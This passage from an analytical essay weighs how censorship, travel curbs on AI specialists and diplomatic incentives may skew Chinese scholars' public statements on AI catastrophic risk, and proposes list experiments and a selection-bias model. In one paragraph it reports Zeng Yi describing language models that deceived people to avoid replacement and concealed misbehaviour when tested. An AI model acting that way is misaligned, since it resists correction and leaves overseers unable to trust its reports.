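The most direct evidence of censorship comes from subjects other than AI. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), a monthly summary by an advocacy group, describes how the authorities controlled news in July 2026 after typhoons and a dam breach in Guangxi killed more than 26 people. Critics on WeChat asked why the dam had failed a year after a costly safety upgrade, and their posts disappeared. That month a platform also apparently blocked a celebratory video by the Communist Youth League for violating regulations, which suggests that even loyal users cannot always predict what the censors will remove.

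Dam safety is normally an engineering subject that a professor could lecture on without trouble, but it became sensitive when people died and someone might be to blame. AI risk could change in the same way. A scholar can probably write about hypothetical loss of control with little danger today, but might find it much harder to publish an article explaining why a Chinese company's system had caused a serious accident. Scholars who fear this may already choose foreign examples, which the AI ethics articles in Zhu's review mostly used.

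### Travel limits on AI specialists

The restrictions that clearly single out AI concern travel. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to a summary in the Taipei Times (2025), officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. GZERO Media (2025) notes that the warning came from officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai and was not a formal ban.

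The advice has since become a requirement for some people. Some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval before going abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026. Officials choose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank. By September the rule covered the spouses and children of some executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to questions about either.

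Separate rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September 2026. They allow the authorities to stop people from leaving China if they consider them a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

These measures are aimed at people who build AI. None of the reports mentions lawyers or international relations specialists, or discusses conversations with foreigners inside China. Bloomberg adds that Beijing has for years restricted travel by some prominent university researchers, who might include professors who advise ministries on AI. At least two people from mainland China still signed the IDAIS declaration in London in 2026, so some participation is still possible.

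The curbs could still change whom foreigners meet. If approval is easier to get for people the authorities trust, foreign interviewers will hear more from scholars close to the official line, or from those whose job is to discuss AI safety abroad. If the curbs keep engineers at home but let policy scholars travel, later lists of Chinese signatories may contain a larger share of policy scholars even if nobody's opinion has changed.

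### Criticism that appeared in print

These limits are easier to judge from what people have published despite them. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects criticism of China's AI boom by academics, officials and executives, nearly all from Chinese media. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that provinces were rushing into AI and could end up with overcapacity and bad debts. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the internet regulator, thought large models were overhyped and still far from being real tools of production. Cai Fang, a labour economist at CASS, denied that the benefits of technological progress trickle down to employment.

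China's leader, Xi Jinping, expressed some of the same doubts in July 2025, when he asked officials whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Scholars can safely repeat his question, so criticism of waste after that date is weaker evidence of independent thinking. But Nie Huihua, an economist at Renmin University, had already said in October 2024 that AI benefits business owners rather than workers, and Sun's remarks date from April 2025.

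Most of these critics doubted that AI would deliver what its promoters promised, which is different from fearing that it will be too powerful. The warnings of existential risk in Fu's collection come from Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, both scientists. So the collection is good evidence that experts can publicly criticise a national priority, but weak evidence that many policy scholars fear catastrophe. Doubts about the hype might even make a scholar less worried, since a system that can't do useful factory work seems unlikely to threaten humanity.

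### Zeng Yi on slowing down

Zeng went further than complaining about waste. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026), he said that it is "better to slow down a bit to lay a solid foundation for safety". He warned that small deviations between a superintelligence's goals and human values could have catastrophic consequences, and he doubted that the standard method of training AI systems on human feedback would work on a superintelligence.

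The interview had first appeared in Chinese on 9 January, on page 7 of the Party's newspaper, People's Daily. The Chinese version is longer and more alarming. In it Zeng names alignment failure and loss of control (失控) as the core risk. He also describes research in which current language models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid bad behaviour when they detected that they were being tested. The English excerpts leave out both passages. If Chinese experts voiced concern mainly to please foreigners, I would expect the English version to be the more alarming one. The editors may have cut for length, and this is a single interview, but the difference counts against that suspicion.

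The interview also suggests limits on what scholars can say in public. Zeng says the developed countries that lead in AI bear greater responsibility, and he recommends the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative to the world. He does not name a Chinese company or ask any Chinese laboratory to stop. He may believe everything he said, but an expert who privately thought DeepSeek was reckless could have given the same interview.

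Zeng is also a prominent scientist with a long record of international work, and a lecturer at a provincial law school might not get the same freedom. The same interview might not be published today. The interviewer's first question treats the concern behind an international petition against superintelligence as reasonable. Since September, when the foreign ministry rejected the American proposal for a slowdown, a scholar who called for one would risk seeming to take the American side.

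Other experts have discussed human control of AI in the state press without going as far. China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) excerpts an interview with Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, about the risks of AI agents. It begins with his view that large models rely on statistics and lack genuine perception. China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026) opens with Li Meng, a former vice minister of science, discussing companion robots. A headline about keeping control of AI is therefore weak evidence that the speaker has a catastrophe in mind.

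Policy researchers can treat superintelligence as a serious subject too. In July 2026 Fudan University published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"), by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), for a forum at the World AI Conference. Its listed advisers include scholars from CASS, Peking University and Renmin University. None of them seems to have considered the subject too dangerous to be associated with, though some may think superintelligence is remote.

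### Xi's mention of loss of control

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the same conference with a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He called for AI to remain "always under human control" and for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also asked his audience to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. Most of the speech was about growth, openness and help for developing countries, and he warned against stretching the concept of national security too far.

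Specialists interpret these phrases differently in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum run by Stanford University's DigiChina project. Rebecca Arcesati, one of the commentators on the CSIS translations, says this is Xi's first known use of 失控 about AI specifically. He had used it in January about future technologies in general. She thinks "inherent" (内生) might refer to flaws in how models are designed, which would bring Xi closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. But she is not sure that China's leaders worry about alignment in that sense. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal used a broader idea of control, which included preserving human judgement and power.

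Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" change, because safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks. She links the change to China's progress. When Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the most advanced systems as other countries' responsibility. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China has to engage with foreign concerns if it wants to lead. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more pre-release testing and stricter rules on what companies can release.

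The speech makes it safer for scholars to discuss loss of control, which makes later discussions harder to interpret. Chinese academics often cite the leader's latest remarks, so 失控 will probably appear in more articles from late 2026 onwards, including articles by people who have given it little thought. If Schaefer is right about regulation, ministries will also want advice on how to prevent loss of control. An analyst who counts articles should treat July 2026 as a break in the series and give more weight to warnings published before then. The break is only partial, because the government-backed safety framework had already mentioned AI escaping human control.

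### Which way the limits push the evidence

Some observers think Chinese experts worry more than they say. Alex Colville, writing for China Media Project, argues that the Party's ambitions for AI as a source of national strength create "serious constraints" on Chinese companies and scientists. A scholar who says AI is advancing too fast is criticising a national priority, and may need a grant from a fund that judges projects by their service to the Party and the state. But Colville's evidence is about the standards chatbots must meet, and he gives no example of a scientist who had to withdraw a warning. By contrast, Zeng's interview shows that a warning can reach millions of the Party's own readers.

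The opposite view is that public worry is exaggerated. Lu points out that China's leaders gain credibility abroad by showing that they share international concerns, and experts who meet foreigners may find it useful to do the same. Talking about catastrophic risk brings them invitations, partnerships and sometimes a role in official diplomacy. This incentive mainly affects the few dozen people who attend international meetings, and it gives a law professor in Wuhan who writes in Chinese for other lawyers little reason to pretend to fear superintelligence.

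A third possibility is that the distortion is small because the authorities tolerate the subject. Research on media censorship in China finds that criticism of the Party's right to rule attracts more censorship, but complaints about the government's performance alone do not. Warnings about AI rarely challenge the Party's rule. Sceptics can publish too. China Daily, for example, printed Dong Ting's argument that countries define AI risk to suit themselves. When people can publish either worried or doubtful opinions, they have less reason to fake them.

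Each of these claims may be right about a different question. Scholars seem free to say that loss of control is possible or would be disastrous, and the evidence on those points is probably only mildly distorted. What China should do about it is a more sensitive question. Nobody quoted in these sources publicly calls for a particular Chinese laboratory to stop, although some scholars may want that. Support for slowing down is the opinion most likely to be understated. Exaggeration is most likely in English-language statements by people with a diplomatic role.

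This judgement rests on a few examples. They are better evidence of what is permitted than of what is forbidden, because if no article makes a claim, that might be because nobody wanted to write one.

### List experiments

A list experiment, suggested earlier for the most sensitive questions in a survey of scholars, can estimate how many people hide an opinion. A version for AI risk might work like this:

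1. The researcher writes three harmless statements, such as "Hospitals should use more AI", "Academics publish too many papers" and "Driverless taxis will be common by 2030".
2. A computer divides the respondents at random into two groups.
3. The first group sees the three statements. The second group sees the same three and a sensitive one, such as "China should slow its most advanced AI projects until developers can prove that people can control them."
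4. Respondents report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones.
5. The researcher subtracts the first group's average from the second group's.
6. The researcher also asks about the sensitive statement directly and compares the two results.

If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.0, the extra 0.4 must come from the added statement, so about 40% of respondents agree with it. If only 25% agree when asked directly, around 15% of respondents are hiding their opinion.

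The method protects respondents because an answer doesn't reveal their view of the sensitive statement unless they agree with all four statements or with none. Researchers reduce this problem by choosing the harmless statements so that few people would accept all of them or reject all of them.

*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) included four list experiments about support for the Chinese government in an online survey. Direct questions overstated support by 16 to 22 percentage points. Another team found a larger gap in two online surveys in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 respondents each. In June, 94% said they supported Xi's leadership when asked directly, but the list experiment's estimate was between 65% and 70%. When asked directly, only 8% of those unwilling to protest gave fear of the consequences as their reason, but nearly 40% of respondents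 in the list experiment agreed that fear kept them from protesting. Other list experiments in China found smaller gaps, and one found none.

None of these studies asked about AI, and no list experiment on AI risk in China appears to exist. The gaps they report are also a poor guide to how much scholars hide their views on AI risk. Support for Xi is among the most sensitive subjects in the country, so people presumably hide their opinions about AI less often. But the survey respondents were anonymous, and scholars who publish under their own names may hide more.

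Other people's self-censorship is also an unreliable guide to professors', because studies disagree about which groups self-censor most. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Political scientists who used a different measure also found more among women, but they found more among older people and the lower and middle classes.

A list experiment on policy scholars would be hard to run because there are so few of them. Suppose again that China has 600, that all of them answer, and that the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of about one. The 95% margin of error, in percentage points, would be roughly

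1.96 × √(1/300 + 1/300) × 100 ≈ 16

That margin is as large as the smallest gap Robinson and Tannenberg found, so a survey could easily miss a real difference of that size. With 2,000 respondents, the margin would be about nine points.

The researcher would also have to decide which opinion is the sensitive one. This is obvious for questions about support for the government, but less so for AI. The sensitive opinion might be that China should slow down or, now that Xi has spoken about loss of control, that this risk is science fiction. Testing both would mean splitting the 600 scholars into three groups of 200, which raises the margin to about 20 points.

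### Twenty who write and eighty who don't

An example with invented numbers shows how much these unknowns matter. Suppose China has 100 policy scholars who work on AI, 20 of them write about catastrophic risk, and 12 of those 20 voice serious concern. The first step is to take every statement at face value.

If nothing is known about the other 80, the share of concerned scholars could be anywhere from 12% to 92%, based on the bounds used earlier for collected statements.

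An analyst can do better by assuming something about who chooses to write. Let *w* be the number of concerned writers, *u* the number of unconcerned writers, and *k* how many times as likely a concerned scholar is to write about the subject as an unconcerned one. Then

concerned share = *w* / (*w* + *k* × *u*)

If concerned and unconcerned scholars are equally likely to write, *k* is 1 and the share who are concerned is 12 / 20, or 60%. If concerned scholars are three times as likely to write, which could happen because people seldom write about dangers they don't believe in, the share is 12 / (12 + 24), or 33%. If concerned scholars are only half as likely to write, perhaps because they think a warning would hurt their careers, the share is 12 / (12 + 4), or 75%.

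False statements widen the range further. If three of the 12 writers who express worry are exaggerating to please an audience, the number who are actually worried falls to nine, and if four of the eight who say they are unworried are secretly worried, it rises to 16.

| What is assumed about the other 80 | 9 of 20 writers really concerned | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9–89% | 12–92% | 16–96% |
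| Concerned scholars three times as likely to write | 21% | 33% | 57% |
| Equally likely | 45% | 60% | 80% |
| Concerned scholars half as likely to write | 62% | 75% | 89% |

With reasonable-sounding assumptions, the same 20 published opinions are therefore consistent with anything from 21% to 89%.

Talking to even a few of the 80 who haven't written would narrow the range. If a researcher picked 20 of them at random, persuaded all 20 to talk, and found eight seriously concerned, that would suggest 32 of the 80, or 44 with the 12 writers added. The 95% margin of error is about 15 either way, so the range would shrink from 12–92 to roughly 29–59. The researcher would have to draw the names from a list of the whole profession rather than rely on introductions. The 20 would also have to be frank, and they would probably be franker with a Chinese colleague they trusted than with a visitor or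 a state-funded researcher.
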